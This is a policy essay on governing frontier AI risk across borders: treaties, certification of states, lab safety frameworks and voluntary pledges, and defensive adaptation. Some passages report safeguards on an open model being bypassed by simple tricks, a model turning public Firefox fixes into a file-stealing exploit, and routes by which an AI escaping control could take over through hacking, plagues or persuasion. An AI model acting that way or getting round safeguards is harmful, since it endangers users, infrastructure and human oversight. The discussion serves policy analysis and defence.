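Most claims for a breach of due diligence arise only after someone has been harmed. In the Srebrenica case, the Court said that a state cannot be held responsible for failing to prevent a genocide that never takes place. But a state can breach duties to notify and consult without causing harm. Argentina won on these duties against Uruguay without proving pollution, though it got only a declaration of the breach. Bosnia got no money either, because the judges could not be sure enough that Serbian efforts would have prevented the massacre. Victims of an AI disaster would face the same obstacle if the lab might have caused it even under good supervision.

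Some invented figures show how much this weakens the incentive to supervise. Let G be what a host state gains each year from lax rules, p the yearly chance that they lead to a disaster, H the cost of that disaster to foreigners, and s the chance that the victims trace it, prove the breach and collect in full. The threat of a claim makes the state tighten its rules only if

p·s·H ≥ G.

If p is 1 per cent and H is a trillion dollars, foreigners lose an average of 10 billion dollars a year. If G is 5 billion, the world as a whole would be better off with stricter rules. But if s is one in ten, the host expects to pay only 1 billion a year, so it stays lax. For a disaster on the scale Bostrom has in mind, s would be close to zero, since no state could pay for it and there might be no court left to hear the claim.

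Due diligence gives other governments grounds to complain and a standard for judging the reply. But to change a reluctant state's conduct before anything goes wrong, they need a way to detect poor supervision and impose consequences for it. Two detailed proposals for AI try to provide this.

### A treaty to prohibit and prevent

In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international body with exclusive control of atomic energy, from the raw materials to the power stations, but the Soviet Union refused. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, left states in control of their nuclear industries and checked that they used them peacefully. Chesterman imagines a similar agency for AI that would help enforce a few red lines, such as a ban on systems that nobody can contain, while states kept most of the regulatory power.

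Baker (2024) notes in *International law and advanced AI* that a treaty could place duties directly on companies, but that states would probably still have to enforce them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction. Each party promises not to build superintelligence and "prohibits and prevents" its development by anyone else within its jurisdiction. Read literally, this wording would put a government in breach if it outlawed development and did its best to stop it but still missed a secret project. Under a due diligence standard, that government might be blameless. Scher and colleagues chose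 the stronger wording because they think a single failure anywhere could kill everyone.

The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than the Chinese lab DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10^22 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either country's inspectors can refuse. Verification relies largely on locating and monitoring AI chips. Each party must also set up an agency to penalise people who do forbidden research, and offer asylum to foreign whistleblowers. A party that discovers a forbidden training run on its territory must stop it and report it, which could be awkward because the report would also be evidence that the party had failed to prevent the run.

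A party accused by another has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, can then order an inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a breach, it can demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions", which include sabotage and air strikes on data centres. The other parties agree in advance not to retaliate.

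The council's weak point is that it decides by consensus. It can quickly order an inspection in Brazil, but China and the United States, which have most of the frontier labs, could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each superpower gather its own intelligence on the other. A superpower that found a violation but could not get the council to agree would have to either tolerate it or attack a nuclear-armed rival. In this respect the treaty depends on the balance of power, much as older arms agreements did.

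Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such a pact would hold if its members could not switch off one another's chips. The great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases this period partly on how fast a rival outside the pact could build a frontier data centre, since the quickest so far took about four months. A longer notice period would make the commitment firmer, but fewer states might join.

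### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that relies on trade. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states rather than firms. National regulators would carry out inspections and license the largest models, the companies that train them and the big data centres. The organization would check whether each state had adopted the standards and could enforce them, much as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering.

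Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chain involved AI from an uncertified state, and could refuse to export chips and other inputs to that state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains a narrower version, in which states without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

Civil aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines but cannot punish anyone. The American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it judges that the country's oversight falls below the agency's standards. No government has to inspect every foreign aircraft, and a country that wants its airlines to reach the big markets has a strong reason to supervise them. The agency also helps states that are willing to supervise their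 airlines but lack the means. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four other countries went there to train staff. Trager and colleagues' organization would likewise monitor companies for any government that asked, which could help a weak state avoid becoming a safe haven.

The penalty is for bad supervision, so states can impose it before any disaster, without having to trace an attack or prove what caused it. The hypothetical host state gains 5 billion dollars a year from lax rules. If auditors notice the laxity in half of all years, and the state then loses 20 billion in trade, its expected loss is 10 billion a year, which gives it good reason to tighten its rules.

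Sanctions often fail because each country would rather leave the cost to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate. They concede that if one key market left, others might follow, and this stronger version of the agreement could collapse.

Trager and colleagues leave inspections to national regulators so that labs' secrets stay within the country. An international inspector who learned how the best models work could pass that knowledge on, and states with frontier labs would not accept that risk. The certifiers would therefore judge regulators whose work they could not fully see. A government that wanted to protect its leading lab could adopt the right laws but appoint lenient inspectors, and outsiders might take years to notice. Trager and colleagues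 want the organization to assess results as well as legislation, but this helps only if outsiders can see the results.

Losing market access would also hurt some states much more than others. The threat would frighten a small country that hoped to host data centres, but the United States and China are the largest suppliers of AI and among the largest markets, so few governments would want to cut off trade with either. Goods are also hard to check, because a car looks the same whether or not an uncertified model helped to design it. The system also leaves out military AI.

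### States that stay outside

A country that refused to join either system would still owe its neighbours due diligence, but it would not have to cap training runs or admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, they expected the next competitor to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

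The states that banned privateering in 1856 could leave the holdouts alone, since a foreign privateer might take some ships but could not destroy a country. Trager and colleagues would make staying out expensive, which should persuade most governments that want to trade. Scher and colleagues would start with sanctions and export controls but would also allow attacks on non-parties. Their draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Most lawyers would not count training a model as an armed attack, and the parties' promise not to retaliate against one another would not bind a non-party that they attacked.

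The UN Security Council can impose duties on all UN members, and so on nearly every state, without waiting for each to agree. It did this in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires members to keep weapons of mass destruction from private actors. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a resolution.

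## The case for private rules that cross borders

A lab that sells access to its models abroad requires every customer to accept its terms of use, whatever treaties the customer's government has signed. If someone in a country without an AI regulator uses a model to plan a cyberattack, the lab can close the account the same day, without asking the Security Council or a foreign police force. Supporters of transnational private governance want firms to use this kind of power on one another as well as on their customers.

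Frontier labs look well placed to set private rules that cross borders. They are few, they understand the technology better than most officials, and a disaster at one would probably bring strict laws and public anger down on all of them. They also don't have to wait until Washington and Beijing trust each other. Because they compete for the same researchers and customers, one lab's good practice can put pressure on the rest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

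Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits cite the practice only to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a lab racing to build superintelligence draws others into the race, when it could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that a leading lab speeds up the field, but thinks it also does more to raise the other labs' standards.

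### Where private authority comes from

In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Green says private actors have authority when they make rules or set standards that others in world politics adopt. She distinguishes two kinds. In delegated authority, states hand a task to a private body. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, governments let private auditors check whether projects in poorer countries had cut emissions, and a UN board could suspend auditors who did the job badly. In entrepreneurial authority, a private body writes a rule without a mandate and has to persuade others to follow it. A research institute and a business council did this with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, now the usual method companies use to count their emissions.

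Green expects states to delegate rule-making to a private body when they agree and already have an organisation that can supervise it. Where they disagree, she expects private entrepreneurs to make rules on their own initiative. The United States and China agree on little about AI, so her theory predicts that most private rules for it will be entrepreneurial, and most are. Companies adopt such rules because they save money, reassure customers or improve a reputation. A common method of counting emissions does all three at little cost, whereas a rule that makes a lab fall behind its rivals may cost the lab more than it brings in.

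Public bodies can also work through private ones without giving them a mandate. Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl call this orchestration in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). An organisation with little power gives an intermediary money, information or endorsement, and the intermediary influences the firms or states the organisation wants to reach. Both the intermediary and those it tries to influence take part voluntarily. The UN Environment Programme, for instance, helped build the Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards thousands of companies use to report on their environmental effects. A government without a frontier lab of its own could do something similar by paying for independent model testing and announcing which testers it trusts. Labs might give those testers access to win customers, but a lab that saw no advantage could refuse.

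### Who can punish a lab

Company safety frameworks are the oldest of these rules in AI. In a framework, a lab states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since followed.

The company itself imposes most of the punishment for breaking its rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), employees can report a breach anonymously to a designated officer or another executive, who must investigate, and the board receives a summary every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its models are safe. The board can change the rules, and Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Everyone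 else can only complain, resign or take their business elsewhere, unless a host state has made such frameworks binding.

Governments tried to turn these separate policies into a common promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them firms from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised to define the level at which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

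Several signers missed the deadline, including the Chinese lab Zhipu, and Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft. Nobody had the power to penalise them. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and the matter went no further.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Members share information about weaknesses in their models and attempts to misuse them. The forum could exclude a member from these exchanges, but it does not inspect or grade members. Competition law also limits what it can do, because an agreement among rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel.

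Technical standards have a clearer penalty. Private auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, and can withdraw the certificate. A lab that loses its certificate also loses any customer that requires one. But the standard covers a company's processes for managing risk, so a well-run company could be certified while training a very dangerous model.

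Insurers can raise a careless lab's premium or refuse to cover it. This pressure works well for harms that a lab could pay for, but badly for catastrophes. Suppose a lab has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a trillion dollars of harm, and its policy pays out at most a billion. A fair premium would be 10 million dollars a year. Halving the risk would spare the public an average loss of 5 billion dollars a year, but would lower the lab's premium by only 5 million.

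Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, can impose the quickest penalty, since a customer without its own data centre has to stop training when the provider closes its account. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that providers check who rents very large amounts of compute, much as banks check their clients, and report worrying cases to the government. A provider knows who pays and how many chips they use, but usually not what they are training. It also loses revenue when it turns a customer away. The firms best able to cut off a frontier lab would lose money on their investments as well, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

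### Two industries after a disaster

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other American operators concluded that a second accident, at any plant, could turn the public and the government against them all. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

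INPO sends teams to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The teams include staff from other operators, who watch their counterparts at work and look for bad habits as well as broken rules. The institute grades the plant. Once a year the chief executives meet in private and hear one another's grades, so an executive with a poor grade has to face the people whose businesses he has put at risk. The operators' mutual insurer requires membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, backs up this system with its power to close a plant.

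Rees shows how much INPO needed that regulator. Its inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did little. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure had failed on its own but worked once the company was losing money every day.

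Emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, because every operator belonged to it and the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time. The system also had failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the commission had noticed the damage.

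The chemical industry had its own disaster in December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership in 1988. Members accepted ten principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and warning local residents. But they assessed their own progress. The association sent no independent inspectors in the early years and expelled nobody for failing to comply.

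King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. American plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, allowing for each plant's size, its industry and the toxicity of what it released. The firms that joined were dirtier than average to begin with, and they then improved more slowly than those that stayed out. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted for firms choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. A likely explanation is that the label gave dirty firms some protection from criticism, whether or not they changed anything. The association began to require independent certification in 2005.

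Inspections and penalties account for much of the difference between the two programmes, but the industries also had different reasons to want them. Suppose an operator saves 10 million dollars by skimping on training, which adds one chance in a thousand of an accident that would cost it 5 billion. Its expected loss is 5 million, so it skimps. If the accident would also cost fifty other operators a billion each, their combined expected loss is 50 million, and they have good reason to pay for inspectors. If an equally likely chemical spill would cost each of a hundred competitors only a million, their combined expected loss is 100,000 dollars, and some of them might gain customers from the firm responsible.

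Like the nuclear operators, frontier labs are few and are exposed to one another's accidents, but they compete more directly. Most American power companies had regional monopolies, so an operator could tell the others about its mistakes without losing customers to them. A lab that let in a team from a rival would reveal its most valuable secrets. Independent inspectors partly solve this problem. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, but these evaluators lack the backing of a common insurer or of a regulator like the one that closed Peach Bottom.

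INPO is also an American body. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a worldwide counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges inspections across borders. This cooperation between rivals is encouraging for AI. But the association has no global regulator to back it up, and Tokyo Electric was a member when three of its reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

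### Promises under competition

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test their models and protect the weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had disclosed about keeping those promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. On protecting weights, the promise that matters most for preventing model theft, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well without disclosing how would also score zero, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct.

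Anthropic's pause policy was a harder test, because the company might have lost its position by keeping it. Its early frameworks implied that it would stop developing or deploying a model if it couldn't adequately safeguard it. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protection, though many readers took the promise as binding. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

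Its main reason was competition. The company argued that if one careful lab stops and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also says that tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. The company adds that some of the strongest security measures would need help from governments, which had moved slowly. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause.

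Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now give no weight to any lab's promises. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own policies. They also worry that the public has lost a clear warning, because a real pause would have attracted far more attention than a published report that risks are high. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They welcome the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time, but note that the company mostly evaluates itself.

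One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives rough numbers for the case against stopping alone. If a lab thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well in its own hands and 60 per cent in a rival's, stopping alone lowers the chance it expects of a good outcome. But the rival may believe the same about itself. If each is equally likely to win the race, each expects a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome from racing and 60 per cent from stopping alone. If slowing down together would raise the chance to 90 per cent, each would do best to slow down if it knew the other was doing so, because racing on alone would give only 80 per cent. Judged on safety only, this is easier to solve than a prisoners' dilemma, because each lab needs only assurance that the other will slow down too. It becomes a prisoners' dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face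 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it, if the profit and prestige of winning matter more to the labs than those ten percentage points.

Anthropic's new policy partly follows this logic. The company promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the catastrophic risks of their models and it cannot yet do the same. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. If every lab adopted this policy and none could check the others' capabilities or safeguards, all of them could keep racing without breaking a promise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related point to Fortune (2026), calling for slowdowns that are predictable and verifiable across the leading labs.

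On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had forced the delay, and that six weeks was a substantial sacrifice because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had also paused training earlier in the year, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced it to. Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence that a lab will give up some of its lead by choice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors at least did not punish it for a short delay.

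The delay probably had little effect on the race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the company kept waiting as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would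 delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he too now wants legislation, including government power to block dangerous training runs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei first called for a slowdown when his company was winning.

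### The Paris Call

Three weeks before Anthropic announced its delay, governments and companies made new promises in Paris. Six states and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, without the Japanese lab Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French lab Mistral. Neither includes the United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese lab.

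Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. They agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves each company room to decide when that is. All signers promised to comply strictly with the safety standards of national authorities and to share information about serious incidents.

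The signers of the Paris Call set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and they appointed nobody to judge whether companies kept their word. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks means of enforcement. On these points it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which included a date for publishing frameworks and a promise to stop if the risk became intolerable. The shared warnings could still be useful, since a lab that learns early about another's accident can check its own systems without falling far behind its competitors.

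### Those who need nothing from the signers

A private rule reaches a firm that joins the scheme or needs something from its members. A start-up that rents its chips and must show its customers a certificate can lose both the chips and the certificate if it breaks the rule. A large lab with its own data centres, plenty of money and customers who don't ask about safety has much less to fear, and a government's secret military project has almost nothing to fear.

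The same holds for individuals. Labs can exclude people who use models on the labs' own servers, and hosting platforms can take down dangerous copies of open-weight models. But someone who already has the weights and a computer that can run them has no account to lose if they break the developer's terms.

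## The case for defending against what cannot be stopped

Supporters of defence expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever states and companies promise one another, and they argue that societies can live with this if they prepare. Someone who has downloaded a capable model still has to break into a computer or make people ill before anyone comes to harm, and supporters would put most of the obstacles at that stage.

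Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A persuasive email may be an advertisement or the start of a fraud. A model that refused to write any would be useless to honest advertisers, and one that refused only the obvious frauds would hardly slow down a criminal who split the job into steps that looked innocent. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff work against a fraudulent message whoever wrote it.

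Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, makes societies more fragile. The methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to enforce the restrictions ever more harshly. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They warn that if nonproliferation is the main defence, a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could leave everyone exposed at once.

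### From a model to a catastrophe

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to a catastrophe into five stages. Somebody develops a capability, it diffuses to more users, one of them uses it in a way that could do harm, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Treaties, licences and labs' safeguards mostly act on development and diffusion. Adaptation takes those two stages as given and reduces the damage that follows, much as countries prepare for a warmer climate while also trying to cut emissions. A society can avoid the harmful use by making it harder or more costly, defend itself so that the attempt fails, or remedy the initial harm before it spreads.

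Suppose a criminal gang uses an open-weight model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records for ransom. Police forces can discourage such attacks by cooperating across borders to arrest the gangs. The hospital can defend itself by fixing known flaws and limiting what each employee's account can access. If the gang gets in anyway, offline copies of the records, backup power and a plan for moving patients can prevent deaths while the network is locked.

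Suppose a small group wants a model's help to make and release a pathogen. Besides advice, the group needs materials, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and orders. If the group still releases a pathogen, filtered indoor air and masks will reduce the number of people it infects at the start. Early detection, isolation, drugs and vaccines can then keep those infections from becoming a pandemic.

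No single layer has to be nearly perfect. If avoidance stops 80 per cent of attempts, defence defeats 90 per cent of the rest, and remedies contain half of the attacks that get through, one attempt in a hundred ends in catastrophe. Police alone would have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts to do as well. But this result holds only if the layers fail independently, and a better model may help an attacker get past all of them. If one attacker in twenty can do so, at least 5 per cent of attempts end in catastrophe, however well the layers work against everyone else.

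Defence also depends less on foreign governments than policing does, though the difference varies by stage. A hospital's backups work whatever other countries do, but DNA screening has the same weakest-link problem as policing, because a company that skips its checks can supply customers abroad.

### The time that defenders have

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that delay alone won't keep a dangerous capability out of reach. The best model at any moment is expensive to train, but the cost of matching its performance then falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

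Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears in the leading models and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Labs can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models closed for a while, and good forecasts can let defenders start preparing earlier. If a hospital group needs 18 months to replace its old software, and an open model will arrive seven months after the closed one, the group needs warning at least 11 months before the closed model exists.

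Cybersecurity went through such an interval in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. This gave the defenders a head start of about four months, which is somewhat shorter than the usual lag of open models, estimated at six to seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

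Fasano and colleagues report that simple tricks got around the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. Even if the comparison is biased towards Claude, anyone who has a model's weights can try to train it to stop refusing.

Months are a short time for a government to build resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that official efforts have been underwhelming. Resilience needs money from legislatures, cooperation between agencies, and work by thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience because the defences would remain useful after the restrictions had failed.

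### Software and pathogens

Software companies have advantages over attackers. They can test their code before release, with access that outsiders lack, and send a fix to all their users over the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software unexpected input. Fuzzers have long outperformed people at this task, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a defensive tool.

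A fix can also help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before releasing them to users. The researchers asked GLM-5.3 to look for fixes that had not yet been released. The model identified which changes closed security holes, then built a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it.

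KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the attack worked on all six versions current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and cost about 1,000 dollars for each. According to a Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), the model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack, and Mozilla fixed the vulnerability on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about 100,000 dollars.

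Getting a fix to users within a week is no longer fast enough if the fix has been public all that time. Mozilla could narrow the gap by shipping fixes sooner after it publishes them, and the failure against Chrome suggests that well-defended software can still be hard to attack. Hospitals, schools and power grid operators are in a worse position because many lack the staff to install fixes promptly.

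A few weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stands by the claim but admits he is nervous about it. He now expects an expensive and turbulent period in which the industry has to change how it works. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that the chaos so far has mostly affected companies that run large digital products. A few months without a disaster is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, but it counts against predictions that such a model would cripple infrastructure as soon as it spread.

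Protection against a new pathogen cannot be sent to everyone at once, as a software update can. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. Eleven months later, in record time, Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a target of 100 days from identifying a new pathogen to having a vaccine ready for use. Ventilation works even against airborne germs that nobody has identified, but owners have to install it building by building, and American health officials only began recommending at least five air changes an hour in 2023.

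In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, imagines a pandemic in 2042 to show how slow and fast measures could work together. Filtered air has already slowed the virus, and pocket testers detect it. Sixty per cent of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay at home if infected. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, so the disease dies out.

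Small differences in how much clean air and masks cut transmission can greatly change the size of an outbreak. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 people, each case would normally infect three others, and each round of infection takes five days. If these measures halve transmission, about 330,000 people will be infected in the round ending on day 100, so even a vaccine that met the 100-day target would come too late for many. If they cut transmission by 63 per cent, the figure is about 800. If they cut it by 70 per cent, the outbreak shrinks from the start. For a pathogen as contagious as measles, where one case can infect twelve or more people, the cut would have to be over 90 per cent.

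Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop biological attacks earlier, by restricting materials and equipment. They argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that defences against ordinary bioterrorists will also work against those with AI. They may be right about which defences work, but AI could change how much defence is needed. If AI makes ten times as many groups capable of an attack, defences that stop the same share of attempts will let ten times as many through.

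### Openness as a check on power

Buterin calls his programme d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they destroy, and to favour those that don't give more power to a central authority. The two aims support each other because free and decentralised societies can look after themselves when defence is easy, whereas he expects easy attack to lead to either a catastrophe or a protector who takes charge and never gives up power. This reverses the Leviathan argument, because good enough defences would remove the need for a sovereign.

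He applies the same reasoning to AI labs. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* summarises an essay in which he attacks a proposal called "Plan C". Under this plan, a supposedly safe company would gain a decisive lead, have rival development halted worldwide, make AI safe in private and then share the benefits. Buterin argues that if several labs tried this, each would see the others as a threat. If one won, a small group of executives and officials might control advanced AI, and most people outside the winner's home country might have no enforceable claim to the gains. He argues that publishing model weights reduces the closed labs' advantage and gives more people defensive tools.

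Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products rely on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the access needed for some safety research. Lambert, too, sees open models as balancing the contest between attackers and defenders.

But open release gives the hospital and the gang the same model on the same day, which ends the adaptation buffer. Restricted access gave defenders a head start in April, but it also let one company decide who counted as a defender. A developer can combine the two policies by restricting access while defenders make repairs, then releasing the model openly. Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a way to make openness safer, since without it the main way to prevent serious harm from open models is to restrict them. Their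 argument supports opening a model once the defences are ready, which may be later than its developer wants.

### Systems that escape control

An AI system that escaped human control would still need ways to act on the world. Buterin lists three ways it might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Defences against human attackers would hinder all three. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that these defences would help. However, they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a speculative risk whose true probability may be zero.

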